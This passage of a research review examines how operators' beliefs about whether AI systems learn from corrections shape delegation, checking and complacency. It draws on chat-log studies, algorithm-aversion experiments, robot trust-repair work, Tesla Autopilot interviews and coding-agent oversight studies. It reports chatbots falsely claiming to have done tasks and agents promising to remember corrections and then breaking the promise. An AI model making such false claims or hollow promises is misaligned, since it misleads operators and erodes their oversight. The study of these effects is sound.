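People sometimes make requests without believing that the system can carry them out. They may be testing it, or pasting in a homework assignment without reading it closely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe what they found as potential misconceptions. In an earlier attempt with more categories, their raters couldn't agree on what users had in mind. Some users, for example, asked whether their code "works", which might mean that they expected the chatbot to run it or just that they wanted a review. The team kept only the categories with clear cases, so the study probably missed beliefs that were hard to detect in users' requests.

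The counting rules probably lowered the memory figure further. The researchers did not count cases where a user mentioned an earlier conversation but pasted in the relevant parts, since such a user seems to know that the chatbot needs the text. The AI screening must also have missed some cases, so all the counts are lower bounds. Because the chatbot offered no accounts, people who wanted an assistant that remembered them had good reason to use a different one.

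### Evidence from people who use AI at work

The developers interviewed for *MemoSync* are the closest of these groups to operators. They seemed more uncertain than mistaken, since most didn't know whether repeating an ignored instruction would help.

The other groups are less like operators. Carla is a clinician, but Adnin and Das did not study her clinical work. The WildChat users were anonymous, so nobody can tell the professional programmers from the students, and at least 17.6% of the 450 conversations looked as if they might contain coursework. The Moscow radiologists who clicked "agree" or "disagree" were professionals, but their clicks, like chat logs, don't show what they believed. A radiologist who clicked "disagree" may have expected the system to improve, or may only have wanted to record the disagreement.

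None of these studies asked clinicians, professional drivers or content moderators whether the AI systems they supervise learn from corrections. There is therefore very little evidence about professional operators, given how many there are. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed Americans used AI for work and 31% said their job required it.

Findings about the public may not apply to operators. An employer can train its operators and choose a product's memory settings, and a person who does the same task every day has more chances to notice a repeated error than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. But operators may have little time to find out why the error came back.

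### Where the beliefs come from

The best-documented source of mistaken beliefs about AI learning is the interface. Adnin and Das found that blind users assumed ChatGPT would later use the corrections in their old conversations because they could still open them. The inference is understandable, but a saved conversation is a record for the user, and the model reads it only if the product includes it in the model's input. This explanation rests on a few interviews, but it connects a particular feature to a particular belief.

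People also pick up theories from each other. The blind users had learned about AI tools from friends, relatives, webinars and news articles as well as from official documentation. O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews with developers who learned what a tool could do partly from other users' experiences. Institutions can pass on muddled ideas too. Lin criticises the American Psychological Association's publishing guidance, which warns that whoever runs a generative AI system will probably have access to what people enter. The warning covers all products alike, although they store and reuse text very differently. A deployer that copied similar wording into its staff guidance would not help operators work out where their corrections go.

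**Assistants sometimes respond as if users' mistaken beliefs were true.** Chat logs are much better evidence of what assistants do than of what users believe. One WildChat user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The chatbot had no access to that conversation but replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot claimed to have set one. When users typed "clear" to reset the conversation, the chatbot never told them that no such command existed.

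The chatbot sometimes stated its limits clearly. For example, it told the user who wanted to recover a system message that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access", in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). This is an undercount, because they searched for set phrases and missed milder hints. In the others, the chatbot might add a caveat, offer a program instead of an answer, attempt the task without mentioning any limits, or falsely claim to have done it.

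The chatbot refused most often when the requested output was hardest to fake. It refused in 62.9% of the conversations in which someone wanted an image or other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those that required web access. A chatbot can easily write a plausible summary of a web page without accessing it.

Users were also less likely to repeat a request for images in another conversation than a request for web access. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. Of the 144 addresses with a misplaced request for web access, 26 (18%) had one in more than one conversation. All 62 conversations about images and other non-text output came from different addresses. People may drop a false expectation once they can see it fail, but those who wanted images may instead have left for another service, and the logs don't show which happened.

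If people have to see an AI fail before they correct their beliefs about it, mistaken beliefs about its learning should be hard to shift. A text model can write "I'll remember that" as easily as it can invent a summary of a web page. The operator can discover that the promise was false only in a later session, by noticing a repeated error and connecting it to the earlier correction. This is an inference, since O'Brien and colleagues did not study promises to learn.

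**Agents promise to do better.** Zhou and colleagues documented agents breaking such promises but did not measure how the promises affect users' beliefs. An operator might well believe a promise that the agent keeps for the rest of the session. Operators may also stop believing these promises over time. The *MemoSync* developer who quoted an agent's apology was complaining about it, and presumably no longer trusted such apologies.

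**Operators get better at using the system.** An operator who sees better answers month after month can easily conclude that the system has learned, when the operator's own prompts have improved. This possible source of the belief is also an inference. Several of the blind users had worked on their prompts, and one said, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." Another, who used ChatGPT five or six times a day, compared it to a partner and said they were getting used to each other's quirks. He had no doubt adapted to ChatGPT, but better prompts would have improved its answers even if it had not adapted to him at all.

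O'Brien and colleagues cite older research on program synthesizers, which are tools that generate code from examples or descriptions. Users tended to believe that giving the tool more information always improves its results. An operator who thinks this way would expect each new correction to improve the system at least a little. But a long list of stored rules can contain some that are out of date or contradict each other.

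Companies that sell AI systems sometimes describe them as trainees or new members of staff. The comparison is useful at first, because it suggests giving clear instructions and checking the work closely, but it becomes misleading later. Human trainees usually remember corrections, so supervisors sensibly check their work less over time. An operator who follows the analogy would also check an AI system less, even though it may have retained none of its corrections. None of the studies here tested whether the comparison has this effect. In interviews, the blind users themselves described AI tools as a "secretary", "partner" and "mentor", so people may well arrive at the idea without a vendor's help.

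**New versions look like learning.** An operator who mistakes an update for learning is right that the system has improved and wrong only about the cause. A Moscow radiologist who had clicked "disagree" for months before an update could easily have overestimated how much the clicks contributed to the improvement. The same confusion is likely with coding agents, since providers often release new models and many of them are better. Updates can also make a system worse, and people then look for other explanations, as drivers have done with their cars' software.

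Operators can check whether a model update fixed an error. If the error stops on the day of a release, including for colleagues who never corrected it, the update is the likely cause. If it stops only for the operator who corrected it, a saved note is more likely. This check requires the provider to announce its updates and the operator to remember roughly when the error last occurred.

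## Delegation after the system makes an error

When an AI system makes a mistake, its operator has to decide whether to give it the next job of the same kind. The developer whose coding agent left debug files behind could keep delegating, do the work by hand or switch to another agent. The choice depends partly on how likely the operator thinks the error is to happen again, and therefore on whether they think the system can learn from it. Most experiments on such choices used forecasting software rather than AI agents, but several directly examined beliefs about learning.

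### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review for forensic scientists, reports that this happened in two kinds of forecasting task, and that in one of them the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

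People who haven't yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, showed 189 South Korean investors the same fund recommendations. Those who thought an AI system had produced them reported slightly more trust than those who thought human experts had (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale). *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some researchers use "algorithm aversion" for any dislike of algorithms, while others reserve it for cases where the algorithm is recognisably the better option. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about oversight, because an operator who stops using a system that performs worse than the alternative has made a good decision.

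Beliefs about learning may be one cause of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues listed "the inability of algorithms to learn" among the reasons earlier writers had given for it. Their own participants thought algorithms were better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but strongly believed that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone with these beliefs may expect a human forecaster to improve after an error but an algorithm to keep repeating it.

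Those ratings don't show that the belief causes the aversion. People may instead expect software to be perfect and feel let down when it isn't. They may also judge an algorithm harshly where using one is still unusual, and Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examined the role of convention in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. The kind of mistake could matter too. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. As the title indicates, people also avoid humans who make such mistakes. Leaving behind a folder full of debug files is a mistake of this kind, so a developer might stop using the agent because of it without having any theory about how software learns.

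### An adviser that improves

To test whether learning matters, researchers need to measure how far people follow advice. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, which compares a person's estimates before and after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of the possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight can fall outside this range if someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. It measures only how far people follow advice, regardless of whether the advice is good.

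In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) used this measure in an online experiment with 452 American crowd workers. Participants imagined managing a call centre and forecast how many calls it would receive on a particular day. They knew the average was 5,000 calls a day, and they saw six relevant facts, such as the day of the week and whether a promotion was running. They completed eight practice rounds, each ending with the true number, and then a ninth round that determined their bonus. In the ninth round, they gave an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own.

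The researchers described the adviser as either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", but its estimates were identical under both descriptions. Two of the six groups first saw the adviser's estimates in the ninth round. The other four also saw them during practice and could see how far off each one was. For two of these four groups, the adviser's error stayed between 4.5% and 6.3%, with no steady improvement. For the other two, it fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth.

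The table shows the average weight of advice in the ninth round, as a percentage.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Prediction software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing before the ninth round | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds of improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the software err without improving gave its advice about half as much weight as people who had never seen it at work. Most of this loss disappeared if the software improved, even though the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was higher (6.3% against 5.5%). A participant who first guessed 5,000 calls and then saw advice of 5,400 would have settled on about 5,160 with the non-improving software and 5,254 with the improving one.

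The evidence for the effect of improvement is moderately strong. The difference between the software that improved (63.6%) and the software that did not (39.9%) was statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between the human (64.2%) and the software that did not improve was significant only at the looser 10% level, so this experiment gives weaker support for algorithm aversion itself. Berger and colleagues also excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually fast or slowly. They kept extreme weights unchanged, and a few of these can noticeably shift the average in a group of about 70 people.

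The extra reliance on the improving software was probably sensible. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the non-improving software's. When two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best policy is to give each a weight of 50%. If the software's error has fallen to 4.5%, its best weight is about 60%, from 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²). By this rough calculation, participants gave the non-improving software too little weight and the improving software about the right amount.

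Participants may not have been thinking about learning at all. Berger and colleagues gave both advisers the same error in the eighth round so that a better last impression could not explain the result. But the improving software had been off by 5.1% or less in each of the last four rounds, while the other adviser had been off by more than 5% in nearly every round before the last. Someone who went only by recent results would also have preferred the improving software. That software also improved without any help from participants, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when they think a system has learned from their own corrections.

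### Hearing that an algorithm learns

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people avoided algorithms that they assumed could not learn from mistakes. People used an algorithm more when the researchers told them it could learn, without relying on a visible run of better results. This is better evidence that the belief itself affects what people choose than Dietvorst and colleagues' ratings are.

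*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people could use algorithms for financial or healthcare tasks, with incentives for good decisions. People used algorithms labelled "learning" more than those without the label. Once the advice became accurate enough, use of the labelled algorithms rose more than use of the others.

A "learning" label doesn't specify what the system learns, from whom or how soon. A provider might truthfully use it for a product retrained twice a year on data from many customers. An operator could easily take it to mean that the product will remember this morning's correction, and that mistaken belief could lead them to delegate more.

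An operator who makes the opposite mistake, and is sure that an agent can't learn, may give up on it after an error that one line in its instruction file would have prevented. Reich and colleagues were concerned with this kind of loss, in which people miss out on good algorithmic advice.

People are not always more lenient about errors when a system learns. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand after a harmful algorithm error if the algorithm used machine learning or seemed more human. This does not contradict the forecasting experiments, because forgiving a company is different from using its software again. People may well use a system more because they think it learns, and then blame its maker more when it causes harm.

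Giving people some control also reduces algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. An operator who corrects an agent also gets some control over its work. If they then delegate more, it may be because they like being able to step in, regardless of what they think the agent has learned.

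### One assistant, several kinds of work

Unlike forecasting software, which does one job, an AI assistant may do many for the same operator. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a one-day trip and answer questions about images. In each of 10 rounds per task, participants could answer for themselves or let an AI system answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images.

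Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the analysis that included both factors, a 10-percentage-point increase in believed accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. So an operator's beliefs about a system are likely to affect what they delegate to it, even if those beliefs are wrong.

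People changed these beliefs slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The comparison treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers. For example, someone who believes the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 of 10 answers right, should lower this estimate to 7/11, or about 64%, after one more error. Participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes, which would be to about 67% in this example.

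This slow revision of beliefs does not necessarily contradict algorithm aversion, which is usually described as an overreaction to errors. The analysis combined reactions to right and wrong answers, so people could have reacted more strongly to errors than to successes without this showing up in the results. It also had no human adviser for comparison. The original experiments on algorithm aversion showed that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans, which could be true even if they are slow to revise their beliefs about both.

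The formula also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same, so that every past error remains relevant. An operator who thinks the system learns will reject this assumption. Suppose an agent has made mistakes in 3 of its last 10 jobs, and the operator corrected it each time. The chance of a mistake in the next job is around 30% if the corrections had no lasting effect, but if they all worked, the three mistakes are of little use in predicting it. A mistaken belief in learning therefore lets the operator dismiss the best available evidence that the agent is unreliable. Biswas and colleagues did not ask about learning, so their experiment does not show how often people reason this way.

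Beliefs also carry over from one task to the next. When participants finished a task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next one with a belief about 3 points higher, even though the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy differed widely between them. An operator who sees an agent do well on one corrected task may therefore trust it a little more with other work. In the PRECEPT experiment, however, a fix that agents had just made did not measurably improve their performance on different problems.

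Outside experiments, people rarely have to choose between delegating everything and delegating nothing. *The guarded engagement loop* points out that people who see a language model make errors may keep using it but change how they interact with it. The developer might still give the agent the coding work but tidy the project folder personally. A study that records only whether people use a system would miss this change.

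### Apologies and promises

Unlike forecasting software, AI agents often apologise for their mistakes and promise to do better. Most research on such statements, which researchers call *trust repair*, involves robots. In *I don't believe you*, Sebo (2019) treats an apology as a statement that "acknowledges both responsibility and regret for a trust violation". Earlier research had found that people think an offender who expresses remorse is less likely to repeat the offence, and that adding a promise to an apology can restore trust faster. An apology may therefore affect delegation much as evidence of learning does, by making the error seem less likely to recur.

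In one experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, 164 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot was made to pick up some wrong boxes and then apologise, deny the mistake, explain it or promise, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." The university reports that promises helped people's ratings of the robot's benevolence and integrity more than apologies or denials did. Those ratings reflect whether people think the robot means well and is honest, which is separate from whether they think it can read a serial number.

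Results are mixed on whether a robot's apology repairs trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which it did and three in which it did not. Repeated failures make repair harder. In another Michigan study, *Three strikes and you are out!*, none of the four responses fully restored trust after three errors. Esterwood warned that people may then give a robot no chance to show that it has improved.

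In its review of earlier experiments, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An agent that says "I'll remember that" and then forgets could therefore lose more of its operator's trust than one that just fixed the problem. This may improve oversight if the operator had trusted the agent too much. But the operator has to notice the repeated error first, and may have stopped checking for it because of the promise.

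The wording of a promise can also help an operator decide whether to believe it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used several scripts for a delivery robot that had made a mistake. In one, the robot apologised and said it would make sure the mistake didn't happen again. In another, it explained that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens. Both scripts suggest that the error won't recur, but only the second gives a reason that someone could check. Similarly, if a coding agent says it has added a rule to the project's instruction file, the developer can check that in a few seconds, which isn't possible if the agent only says "I'll do so from now on".

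*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but it had no condition without an apology, so it can't show whether any of them worked better than no apology. In Han and Ko's second experiment, 294 investors received advice over three rounds, and some of them saw the second recommendation lose money. This single error substantially reduced their trust. Explaining what had gone wrong and the system's limits restored it, and there were some signs that trust ended up higher than at the start.

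The explanation did not make the financial adviser more accurate. Participants with more financial literacy lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation, so expertise may not stop operators from trusting a system again when its fault has been explained well but not fixed. However, Han and Ko measured trust and intentions on rating scales and did not observe anyone investing money.

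An agent's apology is also a poor guide to what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language-model agents that played a strategic game together and could apologise and offer compensation after a bad outcome. An apology gave only limited evidence of whether an agent would then cooperate. Zhou and colleagues' coding agents were no more reliable after acknowledging a correction.

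### Would a false impression of learning have the same effect?

If people delegate more when they think a system learns, they should do so even when they are wrong, since they act on the belief either way. Berger and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. The researchers had written all the estimates of the "Prediction Software" in advance, so participants were responding to a convincing appearance of learning. However, the estimates did get better, whereas an agent that only promises to improve may repeat its mistake in the next session.

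The forecasting experiments don't show that such a belief makes operators accept bad work. They mostly measured how readily people took advice that was worth taking, and the researchers counted higher uptake as a success. In *Watch Me Improve*, the software's later estimates were about as accurate as the participants' own or slightly better, and the researchers did not include a badly wrong estimate to test who would reject it.

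The weights suggest how much error bad advice might cause. Suppose the true number of calls is 5,000, a participant's first guess is exactly right and the software advises 6,000. At the 39.9% weight that people gave the non-improving software, the final forecast would be 5,399, an error of 8.0%. At the 63.6% weight for the improving software, it would be 5,636, an error of 12.7%. The calculation assumes that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice, but many would probably be suspicious of a number so far from their own.

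In the call-centre task, everyone made a forecast before seeing the advice. Operators often have no estimate of their own to compare with the system's output, because they delegate a job to avoid doing it themselves. A false belief that the system learns could therefore be more harmful at work than in the experiment. However, Berger and colleagues cite research in which experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and a professional may recognise a familiar fault at once.

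Biswas and colleagues' grammar task comes closest to testing how people react to bad advice, because the AI was wrong 70% of the time. People delegated less on grammar than on the other two tasks, so they responded to poor performance. But they saw the correct answer after every round, whereas an operator who stops opening the project folder gets no such feedback.

A direct test would need an agent that makes an error, accepts a correction and saves nothing. It would fix the error without comment for half the operators, and for the other half it would also say that it had learned its lesson. The researchers would then plant the same error in some of the later jobs and count how many jobs each group delegated and how many of the errors it caught. None of the experiments described here did this.

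## Monitoring effort and automation complacency

Once an operator has delegated a job, they have to decide how closely to check the result. As an illustration, and not a description of how operators actually decide, checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

The earlier debug-file example assumed that a check always finds the problem. Most checks sometimes miss it, so the rule should include the chance that a check catches an error.

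Suppose an AI agent prepares invoices and 5% of them contain an error. Checking an invoice costs $10 in operator time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $400. A check therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16, for an average net gain of $6 per invoice.

Suppose the operator corrects the agent after every error and believes that it learns from these corrections. The operator then expects the error rate, which starts at 5%, to fall by 10% a week.

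| Week | Error rate the operator expects | What a check seems to be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5.00% | $16.00 |
| 1 | 4.50% | $14.40 |
| 2 | 4.05% | $12.96 |
| 3 | 3.65% | $11.66 |
| 4 | 3.28% | $10.50 |
| 5 | 2.95% | $9.45 |

In week 5 a check seems to be worth less than it costs, so the operator stops checking. If the agent has learned nothing and the error rate is still 5%, ten of the week's 200 invoices contain errors. Checking would have caught eight of them, saving $3,200 for $2,000 worth of time, so stopping loses the firm $1,200 a week, or $6 per invoice.

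The operator's arithmetic is correct. Here, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below 3.125%, so the operator would be right to stop in week 5 if errors fell as expected. A higher cost per missed error would only delay the mistake. At $4,000, the same operator would keep checking until week 27.

### Errors that nobody sees

An operator who stops checking also stops seeing the errors that would show the belief to be wrong. Even while still checking, the operator has little evidence against it. In the first four weeks the operator catches about 32 errors. If the belief were true, the number would be about 25. Chance could easily produce that gap, and few operators keep a tally. From week 5 the operator catches none, which is also what would happen if the agent had stopped making errors. Some missed errors will surface later, perhaps when a customer complains, but the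 complaint may go to someone else.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a related problem mathematically. In its model, a person supervises a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to act, for example by performing a biopsy. The person wants to make the best choice in each case and revises their opinion of the machine as results come in, but they find out whether the machine was right only if they act. A biopsy shows whether the patient had the disease. If the doctor decides against one, there may be no follow-up, and then the doctor learns nothing from the case, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) explains.

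With such one-sided feedback, the supervisor may never find out whether the machine is better than they are. In some conditions, they keep overruling it regularly but never dismiss it entirely. In others, they may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* shows that frequent overruling, usually attributed to algorithm aversion, can also come from the way feedback reaches the supervisor.

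The doctor gets feedback as a by-product of treating patients, while the invoice operator gets it by checking. In both cases, people's beliefs about the machine affect their actions, which determine whether they learn anything new about it. The biopsy model is theoretical, so it shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are among doctors or operators.

Colleagues can make the problem worse. In a study separate from the delegation experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between working alone, accepting an AI system's answer unchecked and verifying it. The simulated people learned the true quality of an answer only when they verified it. When they accepted an answer unchecked, they learned less and formed too favourable an impression.

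Biswas measured overreliance by scoring each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right answer accepted unchecked as 0.5, then averaging over all choices. When people could only share experiences with their contacts, the score was about 0.30, the same as without the contacts. Their opinions of the AI became more alike but no more favourable on average. When they could also see others accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing so more attractive, the score rose to about 0.51. Making verification visible too, or weakening the influence of other people's behaviour, reversed the rise.

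The simulation assumed both the favourable impression and the influence of other people's behaviour, so it can't show that either exists in real operators. It does suggest that when one team member stops checking because of a mistaken belief, colleagues who notice may take this as a sign that the agent has improved, even though the person who stopped has no new evidence.

An operator can avoid the trap by continuing to check a random sample when checking everything no longer seems worthwhile. Gurkan also recommends learning about machines "constantly, not just selectively". In the invoice example, checking 20 of the 200 invoices costs $200 a week. The operator would need more than one clean week, which is very weak evidence that the agent has learned anything. If the error rate is still 5%, there is a 44% chance that a week's sample turns up no errors.

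### Drivers who look away

Drivers have given some of the most detailed accounts of attention fading with experience. Tesla's Autopilot, meant for highways, steers and keeps its distance from the car in front. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended automated driving to city streets. Both need constant supervision from the driver. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 users between February and June 2022. On average they had used Autopilot for about 27 months and FSD Beta for about eight.

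Drivers described watching the road less as they got used to Autopilot. Of the 103 drivers, 46 mentioned complacency, such as taking their eyes off the road, and 22 mentioned relying on Autopilot too much. Nordhoff and colleagues attribute this largely to Autopilot having proved reliable over time. One driver reported going 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another, with almost three years' experience, would look away for a couple of minutes on long straight stretches.

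FSD Beta had nearly the opposite effect. Twenty-five drivers said it increased their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One driver had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Thirty-one drivers said they were better prepared to take over than they were with Autopilot, because they had to be ready to intervene at any moment.

Since 82% of the interviewees had both systems, it was mostly the same people who relaxed with the reliable one and watched the unreliable one. We'd expect this if attention depends on a system's track record. But FSD Beta also drove on harder roads, and Tesla had warned FSD Beta users by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Either of these might have led drivers to watch it closely, even if it had made fewer mistakes.

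Little evidence suggests that drivers looked away because they thought the car was learning. Nine said that FSD Beta had changed their choice of route, and one of the reasons was a wish to contribute to its development. Drivers who gave this reason presumably expected Tesla to use their trips to improve the system. But their belief was about FSD Beta, which needed constant supervision, rather than the system that people had stopped watching. Drivers can also expect a system to improve over time without trusting it now.

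The counts include only the drivers who brought up each behaviour, so they don't estimate how common it is. The researchers recruited mainly through online Tesla communities, 91% of the interviewees were men, and the researchers didn't measure where drivers looked while driving. Autopilot can't be responsible for all of the inattention, because one driver who answered emails with Autopilot on had previously read a newspaper on the phone while driving a Honda Civic.

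*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?* reports on ten people who had never used automated driving, or even adaptive cruise control, and who commuted in a Tesla with Autopilot for a week. In interviews at the end of the week, most had a broadly accurate picture of what the system could do. But some misunderstood where they could use it, particularly in cities, and what their own role as supervisors was.

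Drivers who don't realise they are supposed to monitor the car may watch it too little from the first day, before it has any track record and even if they have no beliefs about whether it learns. The study is too small to show how common this is. The interviews took place after the week of driving, so they also can't show how much the drivers' understanding changed during it.

### Developers who stop approving each step

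Unlike a driver, who may have no time to recover after looking away, a developer can usually review an agent's work before using it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into review afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave the agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

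The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and a quick skim as enough to spot problems. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

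Developers seem to have taken these shortcuts mainly to save effort. Agents produced a great deal of code, and developers found it harder to read than their own. How closely they checked it also depended on the stakes. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

Beliefs about memory affected how some developers supervised agents, but not by making them complacent. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to be completely hands-off, because an agent would make an important technical decision and then forget it hours later, so the developer had the agent work from detailed written specifications. Others said that whenever they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review the code again, since the fix might have changed other parts of it.

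These developers may not be typical. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all of them used agents regularly at work. The interviewer also had not planned to ask what they thought agents learned from corrections.

Providers can observe far more people but usually don't know why those people behave as they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

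Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic thinks people change their strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

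This looks like active monitoring, but it doesn't prove that experienced users check enough. An interruption shows that a user noticed something, but a turn without one could mean either that the user read everything and approved of it or that they weren't watching. Experience may not be the only cause either. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have eventually changed a setting they disliked. People who stay for 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well.

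Checking less can be reasonable when a system improves. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff who believed the agent was getting better would have been right, whatever caused the improvement.

To distinguish complacency from well-founded trust, researchers need to know when the agent is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that met this condition. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more requests.

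In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. Most permission requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. The test results are more worrying, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Those users now make fewer decisions while the agent works, so their oversight depends more on how well they review the work it returns.

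### Checks that miss the error

Operators often check and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

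Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks on the agent's code, but in 23 of these the extra step was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own solution. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though they probably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

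If the invoice operator caught only 39% of errors, then even at an error rate of 5%, a check would be worth about $7.90, less than the $10 it costs. To make checking worthwhile again, the operator would need a cheaper check or a better one, such as recalculating the total from the order.

Poor checks also make a system look better than it is. If 5% of invoices contain errors, an operator who catches 39% of them will see errors in about 2% of invoices. That is below the 3.125% break-even rate for checking in the original example, so the operator might conclude that the agent had improved and stop checking. The participants were usually confident even when their own checks had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

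Feedback may have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements and they were better at recognising a defect, but they did not check more often. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since all participants saw their results before the second round.

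Visible failures seem to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. One of the Tesla drivers similarly described realising "I'm not a passenger" after hitting something on the road.

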